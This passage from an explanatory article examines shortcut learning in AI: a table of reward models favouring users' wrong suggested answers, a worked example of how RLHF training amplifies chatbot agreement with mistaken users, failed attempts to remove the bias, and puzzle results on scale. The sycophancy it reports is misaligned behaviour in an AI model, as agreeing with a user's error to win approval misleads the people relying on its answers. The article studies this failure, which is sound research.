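To measure agreement, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right on its own. They added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model favoured it. A reward model that ignored the suggestions would favour 0% of the wrong ones and 100% of the right ones.

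| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

Size seems to help. The two Skywork-Qwen models share a family and training, but the one with 8 billion parameters accepted wrong suggestions about half as often as the one with 0.6 billion. Still, even the best of the five models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in almost a quarter of cases.

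A small preference in the reward model can become a large one in the chatbot. In the usual method, training rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference in their scores. Suppose that a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, so the odds of agreeing are 0.25, and that the reward model scores agreeing answers 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the chatbot then agrees 65% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high scores, and traces the cause to a bias in how people compared the answers.

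Fein and colleagues reduced the effect of length by removing one direction from the reward model's internal responses, much as the projection method did for image classifiers. Average accuracy on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method did not work for agreement with the user, because whatever made the reward models accept wrong suggestions also made them accept right ones. Users are often right, so a correction that ignores agreement discards some useful evidence of a good answer.

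Written instructions don't reliably prevent shortcuts either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between answers using a text that explicitly discourages flattery and undue agreement, but a reward model fitted to its choices still gave such behaviour a positive weight. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising one shortcut can push training towards others, because reward models rely on several connected cues, including length, agreement and a confident tone.

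### Leftover gaps, or the same mechanism?

These results could mean that large models have mostly outgrown shortcuts and that researchers are finding the last gaps. If so, errors should shrink as models and data grow. Some do, as with the two Skywork-Qwen models. Several of the tests are also designed to find failures. SpurLens reports the worst cue it finds for each object, and counting the legs of a five-legged puma is not something people need a chatbot to do.

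The other reading is that training still favours whatever cue is easy and usually right, and that only the cues have changed. If so, wrong answers should tend to match the usual answer rather than vary at random, and they should appear wherever conflict cases are rare. The leg counts and the sentence patterns fit both predictions, and neither result is surprising given how the roundness weight grew.

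*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,600 puzzles generated for the study in the style of ConceptARC, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B from 2026, solved 63.5% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right in about 1% of the puzzles. It did so in 23%, so for many puzzles it must have found a rule that works in general. In another 70%, it got some grids right and others wrong. A rule that agrees with the intended one only part of the time could produce this pattern, but so could careless errors in applying the right rule. A solver that knows the right rule but makes an error on one grid in ten, on average, would get all ten right only 35% of the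 time. The study did not compare answers with stated rules, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In a second experiment from the same study, Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network from scratch on the three worked examples of each puzzle, and it completed all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. When they gave a network of the same size 24 examples of each puzzle, the figure rose to 58.3%, higher than for any of the large models, which had only three examples. More examples of a puzzle rule out more of the wrong rules that fit the first three.

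This favours the second reading. Scale helps much more when it adds examples that distinguish between the rules than when it adds more of the same. The first reading may still be right about how often people run into these errors in everyday use, which none of these experiments measured. The 2026 models tested, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, are also fairly small models that anyone can download, so the leading commercial models of that year may do better.

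Higher scores on the published tests would not prove that models had stopped taking shortcuts. Later models can learn from pictures of five-legged pumas once those are on the web. Such a model might count pumas' legs correctly but still go by species for animals whose pictures no researcher has altered. The same doubt applies to UNMASK's main test, which used shortcuts that researchers had described years earlier. ConceptARC's puzzles have been public since 2023, and the large models that Mondorf and colleagues tested solved an average of 54% of them, compared with 31% of the new puzzles. The new puzzles may be harder, but the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the old ones during training.
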